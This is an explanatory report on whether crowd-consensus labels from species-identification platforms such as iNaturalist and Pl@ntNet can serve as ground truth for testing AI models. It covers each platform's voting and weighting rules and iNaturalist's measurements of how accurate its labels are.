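# Crowd consensus as ground truth for evaluating AI where experts are scarce: evidence from species identification platforms

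## What is consensus ground truth, and why use it?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers researchers use to score an AI system, though these answers may not all be correct. For consensus ground truth, several people judge the same item, and a fixed rule combines their judgements into one answer. Researchers use it when they have far more items than qualified people can judge. Identifying plants and animals from photographs is one of the largest cases.

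A volunteer might photograph a small weevil on a flower head, upload the picture to iNaturalist, a website and app for recording wild organisms, and give it a species name. If a second volunteer agrees and the record has a date and a place, it gets the platform's top quality status. It can then go out in the next weekly export to an international database that scientists use, even though no weevil specialist has seen it. If an AI system is later tested on the same photograph and returns a different name, can the tester mark it wrong?

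An *observation*, such as the weevil record, consists of photos or sound of an organism, with place and date. Each volunteer's vote is an *identification* of the organism as a *taxon*, a named group at any level, such as a species, genus or family. A *consensus label* is the answer that a platform or dataset derives from several votes by a fixed rule. iNaturalist calls its consensus label the *community taxon*, and it marks observations as *Research Grade* when they have complete data and agreement of more than two thirds, usually on a species. An *evaluation set* is a collection of items with ground-truth answers that testers use to measure an AI system and keep out of its training.

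"Expert" is harder to define. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that iNaturalist has no entry requirement for identifiers and gives experts no extra weight, though they add that most identifiers are experienced. *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (Lefort, Affouard and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team behind Pl@ntNet, a plant-identification app, listed the real botanists among its users. They asked known botanists to name others and added members of the Tela Botanica network with confirmed experience, which gave them 98 people in a dataset of 823,251 users. Agreement with other users would have been a poor way to find these botanists, because so few people ever see the rarer species that a good botanist would score below the average user. An expert, then,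 is someone whose competence is judged by something other than agreement with the crowd. That competence is also limited to particular groups of organisms. For *Determining Minnesota bee species' distributions and phenologies*, researchers took Research Grade records from three difficult bee genera to specialists in bee taxonomy.

### What a label is for

People use the same consensus label for three different purposes, one of which is training models. iNaturalist's image-recognition model learns from the community's identifications, and a taxon enters the model once it has around 100 photos and 60 observations. The January 2026 version covered 112,613 taxa, according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). Some taxa drop out between versions because volunteers have corrected the misidentifications that had qualified them.

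Lefort and colleagues kept testing separate from training. Pl@ntNet's model learns from labels based on everyone's weighted votes. To judge how good those labels were, they treated the answers of 98 botanists as the truth. That gave them 26,811 observations to test on, about 0.4% of the 6.7 million in the dataset. These were the observations a botanist had happened to vote on, not a random sample.

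People can also check a system's work while they use it. Pl@ntNet proposes a species, and the user accepts it or suggests another. According to INRAE's *Pl@ntNet, a success story* (2026), experts still validate both the AI's input and its output.

Labels can be accurate enough for training a model but not for testing it or identifying a particular plant. A model that learns a beetle from several dozen observations may well tolerate a few misnamed ones, provided the mistakes are scattered. Mistakes matter more in testing, because if an item in the evaluation set is misnamed, a correct answer from the model is counted as an error. A farmer who wants to know whether the plant in the field is a particular weed needs that one label to be correct, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

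### The platforms

iNaturalist takes any organism. Scott Loarie, its executive director, put its use at about six million people a month in Sunny Skyz's *Everyday People Are Making Scientific Discoveries With This Free App* (2026), which also gives totals of over 9 million users and more than 300 million observations. Fewer people contribute than look: iNaturalist (2026) counted just over 4 million accounts that had ever added a verifiable observation. Its openly licensed Research Grade records flow to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), the main international store of species records. Callaghan and colleagues report that volunteer platforms of this kind supply at least 80% of GBIF's recent contributions.

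Pl@ntNet covers plants only. Four French research organisations developed it. INRAE, one of the four, reports that it has nearly 25 million users and more than 75,000 species. Unlike iNaturalist, Pl@ntNet gives some users' votes more weight than others'.

eBird, run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, holds birdwatchers' sightings. It passed 2 billion bird observations in June 2025 and gained 140,000 first-time users that year, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026). It is the odd one out, because it leans on regional checklists, observers' records and discussion among local experts more than on a count of votes. That makes it a useful comparison.

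All three have plenty of people who will take a picture or report a bird, but fewer who will identify what is in somebody else's picture. In the City Nature Challenge, a yearly event for recording wildlife in and around cities, 106,354 participants made about 3 million observations in 2026, and 27,642 people made identifications. There were roughly 109 observations for every identifier, and only 40% of the observations had reached Research Grade, according to City Nature Challenge's *CNC 2026 Global Results Infographic* (2026). So volunteers' votes are scarce too, although specialists' votes are scarcer by orders of magnitude.

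### Why there are so few specialists

Europe has many taxonomic authors, but few relative to the number of species they would have to know. In *Balancing the supply and demand for taxonomy*, Groom, De Nolf and colleagues (2026) searched ten years of taxonomic literature and found 31,521 authors at European institutions. There is about one such author for every 17 described species of wasps, bees and ants, one for every 26 species of flies, and one for every 33 species of booklice and lice.

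Those ratios probably overstate the supply of taxonomists, since one relevant paper in a decade was enough to count. *Megabarcoding dark taxa*, a study of scuttle flies, cites an estimate that identifying all life on Earth by traditional methods would take about 15,000 taxonomists, and says the world has too few. That is hard to reconcile with a count of 31,521 in Europe alone, unless most of the authors counted are not taxonomists in the full sense. *Croaking for haste* reviews a dispute in which some biologists make that argument, while others point to rising author numbers and deny that the profession is dying out. Groom and colleagues note that counting authors also misses some expertise, since much knowledge of insects is held by amateurs who seldom publish.

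The sources disagree about the total but agree on the distribution, which matters more here. Groom and colleagues find gaps in expertise for fungi, algae, non-insect invertebrates, and many insect groups. According to the European Commission, 41.4% of insect orders lack sufficient scientific coverage. The shortage also reinforces itself, because nobody assesses the conservation status of a group that nobody studies, and without an assessment no policy creates a reason to pay someone to study it.

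The worst cases are dark taxa, groups with more than a thousand expected species of which taxonomists have described a tenth or less. Canada has about 123 described species of scuttle fly, but DNA sampling has already found 1,095 clusters that look like species. *Toward scalable species descriptions for dark taxa* (Sharkey, Mutanen and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures. It also reports that a traditional identification key for one genus of parasitic wasps in the American tropics would need a chain of almost 7,000 paired descriptions, with the reader choosing one from each pair. Sweden spent two decades on a national insect inventory and identified 1% of the samples to species, according to *Megabarcoding dark taxa*.

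The simplest argument for consensus labels is that, with numbers like these, a project that waits for experts to label everything will never start. Lefort and colleagues make this argument about their own platform, which has too much data to ask botanists to label all of it.

### Is there a fact to get right?

Measuring how accurate votes are requires a way to check them other than more votes, and species identification offers one more often than most fields do. An insect belongs to a species before anyone photographs it, and the species name has a fixed reference point because taxonomists anchor each name to a type specimen, usually in a museum. A specialist with the insect in hand can examine it under a microscope or dissect it. A laboratory can read its DNA barcode, a short standard stretch of the genome, and compare it with a reference library.

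These checks find errors by experts as well as amateurs. In *Facing the infinity*, a study of non-biting midges, researchers identified specimens by eye and then by DNA. The two answers were incompatible in 27 cases, or 9% of the voucher specimens, and each time the study's senior author had misidentified the specimen. Sharkey and colleagues cite a quality check on mosquito identification across laboratories in 19 countries, in which 64% of the answers were correct to species. Researchers have also used DNA to check volunteers' identifications. *Host range of Microsporidia MB in aquatic macrofauna inhabiting Anopheles breeding sites* compared iNaturalist's names for pond animals with DNA barcodes and found complete agreement on the order but only 68% on the family, though many of those observations had never reached Research Grade.

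DNA does not settle every species identification. Sharkey and colleagues put the agreement between barcode clusters and species boundaries drawn from other evidence at 90–95%, and recently separated species can share a barcode. Among Finnish geometrid moths, which specialists have studied intensively by both methods, 301 of 305 clusters matched a recognised species. In the wasp genus *Bracon* in western Europe, 22 of 58 did. When two independent methods find nearly the same species, as they do for the moths, that is strong evidence that the species are real. In groups that have been studied less, a mismatch may mean a wrong name, or it may mean that nobody yet knows where one species ends.

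Species boundaries can also change. Biologists long treated the skipper butterfly *Astraptes fulgerator* as a single species, until differences in DNA barcodes, food plants and caterpillars showed that it was at least ten. A label assigned before that discovery was correct under the taxonomy at the time, but is now too broad to identify the species.

A more common problem is that the photograph doesn't show the features needed to identify the species. In *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs*, some pairs of species could be told apart only by the colour of the hairs on one segment of the abdomen, which the photograph has to show clearly. In *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs*, nearly all the slugs of one family could not be identified to species from any photograph, because their distinguishing features are in the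 reproductive system. The best answer for such a photograph is a genus or a family, and an AI system that gives one has done better than two volunteers who agreed on a species, even if they happened to guess correctly.

### How answer keys are made

*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper for machine-learning researchers, argues that every ground truth is a human construction. It describes four common ways of making one, each involving choices that later users rarely see.

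Even direct measurement, which looks the safest, can give wrong labels. Researchers who catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars could count a crater as fresh only if they had an image of the same spot from before the impact, so they probably recorded some new craters as old. Labels from expert interpretation can also be unreliable. A widely used mushroom dataset from 1981 took its labels from a field guide and listed species of unknown edibility as "poisonous", and nobody who scores a classifier on it today can tell which those were. Crowd consensus built ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern computer vision. About 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries confirmed whether a picture showed a given thing, and the makers kept the pictures with enough agreement. The paper's other example of crowd consensus is birdwatchers' records, which it calls BirdNet, though the work it cites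 describes eBird. Finally, the makers of synthetic data know the correct labels because they create the features themselves, as when researchers insert artificial nodules into lung scans.

Species labels usually combine expert interpretation with crowd consensus, and DNA adds evidence that is closer to measurement. Making these labels involves choosing whose taxonomy to follow, which rank to require, and what to do with observations that nobody can resolve. Rank alone can greatly change a result. Högberg and colleagues cite a model that sorted the Martian surface into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When its makers regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a newly trained model reached 92%. Asking for an insect's family instead of its species is the same sort of choice.

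They also reject both the idea that labellers are always right and the idea that they neutrally record what is there. Medical specialists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, and crowds vary at least as much. The midge and mosquito results also support this conclusion.

Their objection to majority votes applies less well to species identification. They argue that a vote can discard differences that are not mistakes, since one person may reasonably hear a sentence as friendly and another as sarcastic. But two people who give a weevil different species names cannot both be right, unless the names are synonyms. Their disagreement is still worth keeping, because it may show that the picture is not good enough to identify the species.

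### Evidence of the truth, or its definition?

People construct the answer key, but the weevil's species doesn't depend on their opinions, so the key can be wrong. People who use the term "ground truth" often conflate two claims about whether the key matches the insect.

The modest claim is that consensus is evidence. If two people independently give an insect the same name, the name is more likely to be right than if only one did. How much more likely depends on who they are, whether the second person looked properly or just clicked "agree", and whether the photograph shows the features needed to identify the insect. The stronger claim is that consensus defines the answer, so the name is right because people agreed on it. This is true of some questions, such as whether an observation is Research Grade, which depends only on the votes and the platform's other criteria. It may be nearly true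 of whether a sentence sounds rude, since rudeness is mostly a matter of how people take it.

The second claim is false for the name of an organism, and the people closest to the data do not make it. Callaghan and colleagues, two of whom are iNaturalist staff, warn that Research Grade does not guarantee a correct identification and tell researchers to verify observations as appropriate. The mistake comes later, when evaluators count every mismatch between a model's answer and the label as an error and publish the model's agreement with volunteers as its accuracy.

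An AI system can disagree with the consensus without being wrong, because everyone who voted could be mistaken. The Government of British Columbia's *An iNaturalist big bang* describes a weevil that someone in the province posted to iNaturalist with a poor photo and the wrong name. It turned out to be *Bangasternus fausti*, a species new to the province, and the find was published in a beetle journal. If a second volunteer had agreed with the first name, the consensus label would have been wrong, and an AI system that answered *Bangasternus* would have been marked wrong. A tester could record that the system disagreed with two volunteers, but to call it wrong, the tester would also need to know how often two such volunteers are right about weevils.

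## How do the platforms turn votes into a label?

iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet both collect votes from people of very mixed skill, so their labels depend heavily on how they count those votes. iNaturalist marks a record of a weevil Research Grade if two volunteers agree on its name. On Pl@ntNet, one experienced user can settle a plant's name that two agreeing newcomers could not.

### Votes on a tree

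iNaturalist did not always have a shared label. Until 2014 the person who posted an observation controlled its name, and other people's identifications changed nothing until that person accepted them. Ken-ichi Ueda (2014), in *community identifications*, a discussion among the site's founders and users, described the trouble this caused. Many people posted a few records and never came back, so even when others supplied a name, the record stayed without one. He proposed a community taxon, roughly the taxon that more than two thirds of identifiers agree on.

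Agreement is hard to count because people vote at different levels. One person may write "snake" and another "kingsnake" without contradicting each other. According to iNaturalist's *What is the Community Taxon?* (2019), each identification therefore counts as a vote for the taxon it names and for every larger group that contains it. A vote for a kingsnake is also a vote for snakes, reptiles and animals. When two people name taxa on different branches of the taxonomic tree, each vote counts against the other branch, up to the group where the branches meet.

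The site then scores every taxon that someone has named, along with the groups that contain it. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* gives the formula:

score = agreements / (agreements + disagreements + ancestor disagreements)

An agreement is a vote for the taxon or for anything inside it. A disagreement is a vote for a taxon on another branch. An ancestor disagreement is a vote for a larger group by someone who also states that they reject the finer name. A taxon passes if it has at least two identifications and a score above 2/3, and the finest taxon that passes becomes the community taxon.

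iNaturalist gives the example of one vote for a kingsnake and one for a rattlesnake. The kingsnake genus, *Lampropeltis*, has one agreement and one disagreement, so its score is 1/2. The rattlesnake's score is also 1/2. Each has only one identification, so neither has a high enough score or enough identifications to become the community taxon. But both votes agree with Serpentes, the suborder that contains all snakes. With two agreements and no disagreements, Serpentes has a score of 1 and becomes the community taxon.

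If a third person now votes for a kingsnake, the label doesn't change, because the genus has 2 of 3 votes and needs more than two thirds. If a fourth person votes the same way, the genus has 3 of 4 votes and the label moves down to *Lampropeltis*. In general, a name needs more than twice as many supporters as opponents, such as three against one or five against two. iNaturalist accepts that this rule slightly favors dissenters because they have often turned out to be right.

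A vote for a broad group, such as a family, does not affect the scores of the species within it if the voter is not disputing a finer identification. In the example in iNaturalist's *How do Identifications Work?*, one person places an insect in the ladybird family, one names the three-banded ladybird, and three name the seven-spotted ladybird. The family vote counts only towards the family, so the seven-spotted ladybird scores 3/4 and passes.

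This has an odd consequence, which users argued over in a forum thread, *Community taxon algorithm tweaks*. Suppose one person identifies an animal as a spider, three identify it as a harvestman, which is a different order of arachnid, and two identify it as the harvestman species *Mitopus morio*. Harvestmen win by five votes to one at the level of order, but at the level of species the site compares only the two votes for *Mitopus morio* with the one for a spider, gets 2/3, and rejects the species. The three "harvestman" votes contradict the spider vote just as clearly, but they don't count at the species level, so adding more of them wouldn't change the result.

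One user in the thread pointed to European harvestmen, where 348 observations were labeled only to the level of order. Another checked the first 30 and found the problem in 16. The problem is small relative to the roughly 31,000 harvestman observations in Europe, but it takes up the time of the few people who can identify these animals. A third user defended the rule with the example of female red-winged blackbirds, which look like sparrows. If two people have called one a Savannah sparrow, a single vote for the blackbird takes the record out of Research Grade. If the site ignored outvoted dissenters, that correction could disappear before anyone looked at it.

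### Rejecting a name without offering another

People can often see that a name is wrong, or that the photo doesn't justify it, without being able to supply a better one. Under the 2014 rule, the site inferred such objections from the order of the votes. If two people voted for *Homo sapiens* and a third then voted for the genus *Homo*, the site counted the third vote as a rejection of the species. The species scored 2/3 and the label went back up to the genus. The same vote for *Homo* would not have counted against the species if it had come first.

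According to iNaturalist's *Identification Disagreements Are Now Explicit*, anyone who names a larger group containing the current community taxon must now say whether they disagree with that taxon. Before this change, many people who meant only "I can't tell" were unknowingly voting against a name.

Choosing to disagree still counts for more than many people intend. Suppose one person identifies a seven-spotted lady beetle, and a second votes for the lady beetle family and chooses to disagree. Three more people then identify an Asian lady beetle. iNaturalist counts the second person's vote against everything below the family, even species nobody had suggested yet. Leaving aside the ranks between family and species, the Asian lady beetle therefore scores 3/5 and the label stays at the family. If the vote counted only against the seven-spotted species, the Asian lady beetle would score 3/4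 and pass.

iNaturalist acknowledged in 2019 that most users mean the narrower objection, and planned to offer both. In later comments under iNaturalist's *Clarifying Ancestor Disagreements*, a copy of the same post on the platform's Australian site, Scott Loarie wrote that there were no plans to change how disagreement works. The broad objection does have a use. Where a photograph can't show the species, as with the slugs whose distinguishing features are internal, a person who votes for the genus and disagrees can stop two confident guesses from becoming a species label.

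### From a community taxon to Research Grade

The name at the top of an observation's page is the *observation taxon*, which iNaturalist also uses when it shares records with data partners. It can differ from the community taxon. If there is only one identification, the observation taxon follows it. Observers can also reject the community taxon on their own records. The observation taxon then follows the observer's vote, and the record can reach Research Grade only if the community comes to agree with the observer.

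The two names can also differ when nobody has disagreed. If one person votes "snake" and another "kingsnake", the community taxon is Serpentes, which both support, but the observation taxon is *Lampropeltis*, the finest name that nobody disputes. Some staff liked this because one good identification could move a record forward. The developer who announced the change for iNaturalist expected careless identifiers to push more records towards wrong names. He also thought it might discourage people from clicking "agree" just to get a record to species level, which would leave more errors in "Needs ID" and fewer in Research Grade.

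iNaturalist found that a record could become Research Grade at a subspecies that only one person had supported. This could happen when the first person named a subspecies and the second named only the species, because the community taxon was then the species while the observation taxon was the subspecies. Since 2 October 2025, the two taxa must match before a record can be Research Grade. Such a record now stays in Needs ID until it gets a second vote for the subspecies or a vote for the species that explicitly disagrees with the subspecies.

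The order of the votes still matters. If the species vote comes first and the subspecies vote second, the observation taxon stays at the species and the record keeps its Research Grade. iNaturalist made this exception because observers disliked it when one person's subspecies vote reopened a finished record. In January 2026 iNaturalist asked its users to vote on a different treatment of subspecies.

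Research Grade requires more than the label, and iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* lists the other conditions. The record must have complete data and show a wild organism. Users can also vote that the date or place looks wrong, that the pictures show unrelated organisms, or that someone used AI to add or replace part of the image. A record that fails, such as one of a garden rose, becomes "Casual" even if its name is certain. The site itself casts a vote that a record is not wild if the surrounding county or similar area has at least ten other observations of the same genus or finer taxon and users have marked at least 80% of them as not wild.

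Research Grade normally requires a species, but when a photograph can't show one, users can vote that the community taxon can't be improved. If the taxon is finer than a family, such as a genus, the record then becomes Research Grade at that level. If it is a family or broader, the record becomes Casual, the grade iNaturalist also gives to cultivated plants. An evaluation set built from Research Grade records will therefore leave out photographs for which a family is the best possible answer.

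### Pl@ntNet's weighted vote

In the 2014 discussion, several users wanted iNaturalist to give experts more weight, and one proposed that the weight depend on the group of organisms and the region. Others objected that experts also misidentify photographs. Ueda put the question off, but wrote that any reputation on the site would be "earned, not bestowed from on high". iNaturalist still counts all votes equally, while Pl@ntNet built a system of earned reputation.

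On Pl@ntNet, each user has a weight. For each observation, the algorithm that Lefort and colleagues describe adds up the weights of the users who chose each species, and the species with the largest total becomes the label. Only people vote, but when a user accepts the AI's suggestion, that counts as a vote for the suggested species.

The label is *valid* if it has enough support, with a total weight of at least 2, and enough agreement among voters, with that weight making up at least 0.7 of all the weight on the observation. *Cooperative learning for biodiversity monitoring* (Joly, Bonnet and colleagues, 2023) explains that Pl@ntNet trains its AI only on valid observations and shows users only valid ones as examples of a species. Pl@ntNet's *FAQ* adds that users must also approve the quality of the pictures.

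A user's weight depends on n, the number of different species that user has correctly identified:

w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

For a user with two species, this gives 1.41 − 1.15 + 0.74, or about 1.0. For eight species it gives 2.83 − 1.52 + 0.74, or about 2.05, and for a hundred it gives 10 − 2.51 + 0.74, or about 8.2.

| Species correctly identified (n) | Weight (w) | Agreeing users of this kind needed for a valid label |
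|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 8.23 | 1 |

The subtracted term, n^0.2, matters most when n is small, and it reduces the weight of people who have tried the app only once or twice. For larger n the square root dominates, so a botanist with 400 species has a little over twice the weight of one with 100. The team chose the constants to fit what it already knew about its users, and it has changed them. In the 2023 slides by Joly and colleagues, a newcomer's weight was 0.3, less than half the later figure.

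A user with eight or more species is "self-validating", meaning their vote alone makes a label valid. Other users can still invalidate the label. If one newcomer names a different species, a user with eight species holds 2.05 of the total weight of 2.80, or 73%, and the label stays valid. If a second newcomer agrees with the first, that share falls to 58%. The observation keeps its name, which still has the most weight, but it is no longer valid and drops out of the training data.

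A species counts fully toward n if the user posted the observation and the resulting label is valid. It counts for a tenth if the user has identified it only by voting on other people's observations. Lefort and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that someone standing in front of the plant has more information. The lower weight also makes it harder to build a reputation by voting alone, since a user who never posts a plant needs about 80 species to become self-validating.

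Labels and weights depend on each other, so the algorithm computes them together. It begins by giving every user a weight of 0.74 and computing a label for each observation. At this point an observation needs three agreeing users to be valid. The algorithm then counts how many species each user has right according to these labels and recomputes the weights. With the new weights, some users can validate a label alone or in pairs, so more observations become valid and some users' counts rise again. The algorithm repeats these steps until the labels and weights stop changing. In daily use, Joly and colleagues ran one round each night, which took two to three hours and covered only the users and observations affected by that day's activity.

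"Correctly identified" therefore means that a vote matches the current label, and most observations have no outside check. When a self-validating user posts a plant and names it, the label is valid at once, so the species counts towards n and raises the user's own weight. A wrong name raises it by the same amount unless somebody objects.

### Why count species?

A more obvious way to weight users would be to estimate how often each one is right. The standard statistical method goes further and estimates, for each user and each pair of species, how often that user mistakes one for the other. Lefort and colleagues calculate that this would require estimating about 10^14 numbers for their dataset, which has 11,425 species. The data could not support that many estimates, since 310,564 users had voted exactly once.

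A single accuracy figure would overrate some users because, as Joly and colleagues point out, a user may be highly successful on only a few very common species. Someone who has posted 200 common poppies and named them all correctly has an accuracy of 100% but only one correctly identified species (n = 1), so Pl@ntNet gives that person a newcomer's weight. A botanist who correctly identifies 270 of the 300 species they attempt has a lower accuracy but a weight of about 14. Weights based on agreement with other users would penalise people who know rare plants, as they would in the search for botanists.

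There was also a social reason. Users can understand a count of species, and according to the slides, "people love leaderboards". Pl@ntNet ranks users by how many species they have illustrated with validated observations, so the number that gives them influence is close to one they already enjoy increasing.

But counting species measures breadth, which is an imperfect guide to reliability. The formula subtracts nothing for mistakes, so a user who guesses at everything and gets 100 species right has the same weight as one who gets 100 right by voting only when sure. A user's weight is also the same for every plant, even if they earned their 8.2 on alpine flowers and are now voting on a difficult grass. Since expertise is usually limited to particular groups, the 2014 suggestion to give each user a separate weight for each group and region fits it better. But Pl@ntNet has so few votes per user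 that it would have trouble estimating those weights.

### The same votes under both rules

The table applies both rules to a few simple sets of votes. In each example, the plant is wild, the observation has complete data and good pictures, and species A and B belong to the same genus.

| Votes | iNaturalist | Pl@ntNet |
|---|---|---|
| One newcomer says A | A, Needs ID | A, not valid |
| One user with 100 species says A | A, Needs ID | A, valid |
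| Two newcomers say A | A, Research Grade | A, not valid |
| One newcomer says A, another says B | The genus, Needs ID | Tie, not valid |
| Two newcomers say A, one user with 100 species says B | The genus, Needs ID | B, valid, with 85% of the weight |

iNaturalist's rule assumes that a second opinion is worth having whoever gives it, even though some people click "agree" too readily. Ueda already saw this in 2014 and thought it a minor problem. Pl@ntNet's rule assumes that a record of naming many species predicts whether the next name is right, so it does without the second opinion when the first comes from someone with such a record. That makes it more exposed to one trusted person's mistake.

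The platforms also handle disagreement differently. iNaturalist falls back to a coarser name, which is often correct and still useful. If two people name different species in the same genus, for example, the observation is labelled with the genus. Pl@ntNet's algorithm works only with species, so it treats a dispute between two sister species the same as one between an oak and an orchid. When the votes are too weak, it keeps the leading species name but marks it as not valid. Someone who downloads the labels without the validity marks would get a species name for nearly every observation, including those where a single newcomer guessed.

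Withholding labels until there are enough votes loses a lot of data when votes are scarce. The Pl@ntNet dataset, which covers southwestern Europe, averages only 1.3 votes per observation, so any rule that requires two votes will discard most of it. Lefort and colleagues tried a simplified version of iNaturalist's rule on these data and kept only 23% of the observations. A simple majority vote keeps them all, including the wrong identifications. Discarding observations can also remove a rare species from the training data altogether, so that a model can't learn to identify it. The simplified rule is stricter than iNaturalist's in having no coarser taxa to fall back on, but more lenient in accepting agreement of exactly two thirds. Its results, including its poorer match with the botanists' answers, therefore don't transfer directly to iNaturalist.

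On both platforms, an observation's label can change without any new votes on it. On Pl@ntNet this happens when a voter's weight changes because of what they or others did elsewhere. On iNaturalist it can happen when taxonomists move a group. For example, votes for "dinosaur" and "bird" conflict until the site places birds within the dinosaurs. By contrast, the matching rule of October 2025 takes effect on an older record only when someone next adds or changes something on it, even if they only mark it as a favourite, as iNaturalist staff member tiwane (2025) explained in *Unexpected Research-Grade to Casual Behavior?*. Two records with identical votes can therefore have different grades because only one has had any activity since the rule was introduced. Anyone who takes an answer key from either platform needs to save the votes and the date along with the labels, or they may be unable to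 reconstruct why an item had a particular label.

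## How accurate are consensus labels, and where do they fail?

iNaturalist estimates that about 95% of its Research Grade names are correct, based on experiments it has run since January 2024 in which experienced identifiers checked random samples of its records. Most of those records show common, easily recognised species, so accuracy can be much lower for groups that are hard to identify. The identifiers could also see the names others had already given, so the 95% estimate may be too high.

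### How iNaturalist checked its labels

For each experiment, iNaturalist draws a random sample of observations and sends each one to several users, whom it calls validators. They identify it as specifically as they can, and they may look things up. iNaturalist then compares their answers with the name the observation had at the time of sampling.

Suppose that name was Painted Lady, a butterfly. The record counts as correct if a validator also answers "Painted Lady" and incorrect if the validator answers "West Coast Lady", a similar species. If the validator gives only the genus, the record counts as incorrect if the validator states that the photo doesn't justify the species name, and uncertain if the validator can't tell. Records also count as uncertain when validators contradict each other or no validator looks at them.

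A user needs at least three "improving" identifications of a taxon to qualify as a validator for it. An identification is improving if it was the first to suggest a taxon that the community later agreed with. For example, if one person identifies an insect as a butterfly, a second identifies it as a Red Admiral and a third agrees with the second, the second person gains one improving identification for Red Admiral.

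In the first round, 887 of the 1,232 people whom iNaturalist contacted took part. They covered 96% of the 1,000 observations, with an average of four validators per observation. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, 95% of the 534 Research Grade observations in the sample were correct, 3% were uncertain and 2% were incorrect. Later rounds used larger samples and matched validators to places they knew better.

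| Round | Observations sampled | Where validators had earned their three identifications | Research Grade correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1, January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| v0.2, February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| v0.3, March 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| v0.4, May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country where possible | 95% |
| v0.5, December 2025 | 10,000 | Same country | 91% |

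By the end of the fourth round, validators had assessed 22,000 observations, 12,464 of them Research Grade, according to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024). With that many records, chance has little effect on the overall average accuracy. But all the rounds used much the same method and would share any bias in it, so similar results across rounds can't show whether the validators were right.

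### Why the 2025 figure fell

iNaturalist reports accuracy as the share of records that validators confirmed, so every record they couldn't confirm lowers it. Reported accuracy was four points lower in 2025 than in the first round because the share of uncertain records rose from 3% to 8%, while the share of incorrect records fell from 2% to 1%.

iNaturalist counted about 5,000 correct Research Grade records in that round, about 450 uncertain ones and 76 incorrect ones. If all the uncertain names were right, accuracy would be about 99%, and if they were all wrong it would be 91%. Loarie gave the same kind of range for the first round, 95% to 98%.

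iNaturalist explained the uncertain records as ones that qualified validators had not reviewed in time, and wrote that many were almost certainly correct. It had contacted about 1,000 fewer validators than before, which may well account for the increase. But the explanation doesn't fit its own scoring rules, under which a record can also be uncertain because a validator looked at it and couldn't confirm the name. In the first round, only 3 of the 14 uncertain Research Grade records lacked a validator's answer. For another 7, validators had looked and could not settle the species, and for the remaining 4 they had contradicted each other. Callaghan and colleagues describe the 8% as records with uncertainty in their identification, which is closer to what the category contains.

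### What the average hides

A user in the forum thread *iNat data quality in comparison to 'expert knowledge'* argued that accuracy varies too much between groups for a single site-wide figure to be much help. People who use the data need to know the accuracy of the part they use.

iNaturalist attributes the high average accuracy largely to common, easily identified species such as mallards and monarch butterflies, which make up a large share of the records. Half of the 1,000 observations in the first sample were of taxa with more than 16,000 observations each, and only 132 were of taxa with fewer than 1,000. One participant reviewed the African Research Grade records and judged 9 of the 12 animal species unmistakable.

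Consensus labels are less accurate where identification is harder. In the third round, 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct (95% confidence interval 68% to 91%; iNaturalist, 2024). For rare North American insects, the estimate after five rounds was 76% (64% to 85%). That estimate is based on only 74 records, although validators had by then assessed more than 18,600 Research Grade observations in all.

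These figures count uncertain records as well as wrong ones against accuracy, so the share of names that are wrong may be less than a fifth for fungi and a quarter for insects. In the first round, rarer taxa had a lower share of correct records, and Loarie suspected that this came more from uncertain names than from incorrect ones. Uncertain names would be a milder problem for the science, but they would leave a tester with just as few confirmed answers.

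There is hardly any evidence for some groups. The first two rounds together included five Research Grade records of African insects from taxa with fewer than 1,000 observations. Three of the five were correct, which gives an estimate of 60% with an interval of 15% to 95%. A random sample would have to be very large to fix this. The first sample of 1,000 contained only 20 African Research Grade records, so Loarie calculated that getting 1,000 of them would take a worldwide sample of 50,000. After four rounds, iNaturalist still had too few records to judge any of its rare groups, which it by then defined as taxa with fewer than 100 observations. It concluded that it would probably have to sample rare taxa deliberately. One participant had suggested keeping the draws random but giving less weight to records of heavily observed groups, so that a sample of 10,000 might contain 5 mallards instead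 of 25.

Accuracy also depends on how many identifications a record has. In the second round, 97% of Research Grade records were correct, compared with 79% of Needs ID records, which often have only one identification.

Names on Needs ID records are also less specific. iNaturalist measures precision by dividing 1 by the number of species a name could refer to, so a record identified only to a genus of four species scores 25%. In the first round, average precision was 99% for Research Grade records, but 75% when Needs ID records were included. Precision has to be reported alongside accuracy because a platform could get nearly all its labels right by using only broad names such as "insect".

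Labels may also become more accurate with time. In early 2026 iNaturalist ran round v0.6 with another 10,000 observations. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a forum thread about the results, users noticed that recent observations had larger shares of incorrect and uncertain names than older ones. The simplest explanation was that people have had years to correct an observation from 2018 and only weeks to correct one from last month. Others suggested that iNaturalist now attracts less experienced observers or covers more difficult organisms and regions. The trend is weak. The sample had only 24 observations from 2015 and 45 from 2016, and one user considered the results from 2017 to 2024 practically flat. According to the thread, taxa with 100 or fewer observations did worst in this round and taxa with more than 100,000 did best.

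### Validators who could see the answer

All these figures assume that the validators were right. iNaturalist let them see the existing identifications, including those that other validators had just added, and many participants objected. Someone who doesn't know a group well may agree with a name because four people already have.

Loarie replied that the experiment measured the accuracy of records, not the skill of validators, and that only a study of both would need blind review, in which validators can't see earlier names. This reply works only if validators give the right answer whether or not they see those names, which the critics doubted.

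iNaturalist did have some evidence on the point. Validators contradicted one another on 1.6% of records in the first round and 1.2% in the second, though it conceded that the real rate might be higher because they could see each other's answers. It also argued that with four validators per record, the others would probably catch one person's mistake. That depends on how independently they judge, and people who can read each other's answers are not fully independent.

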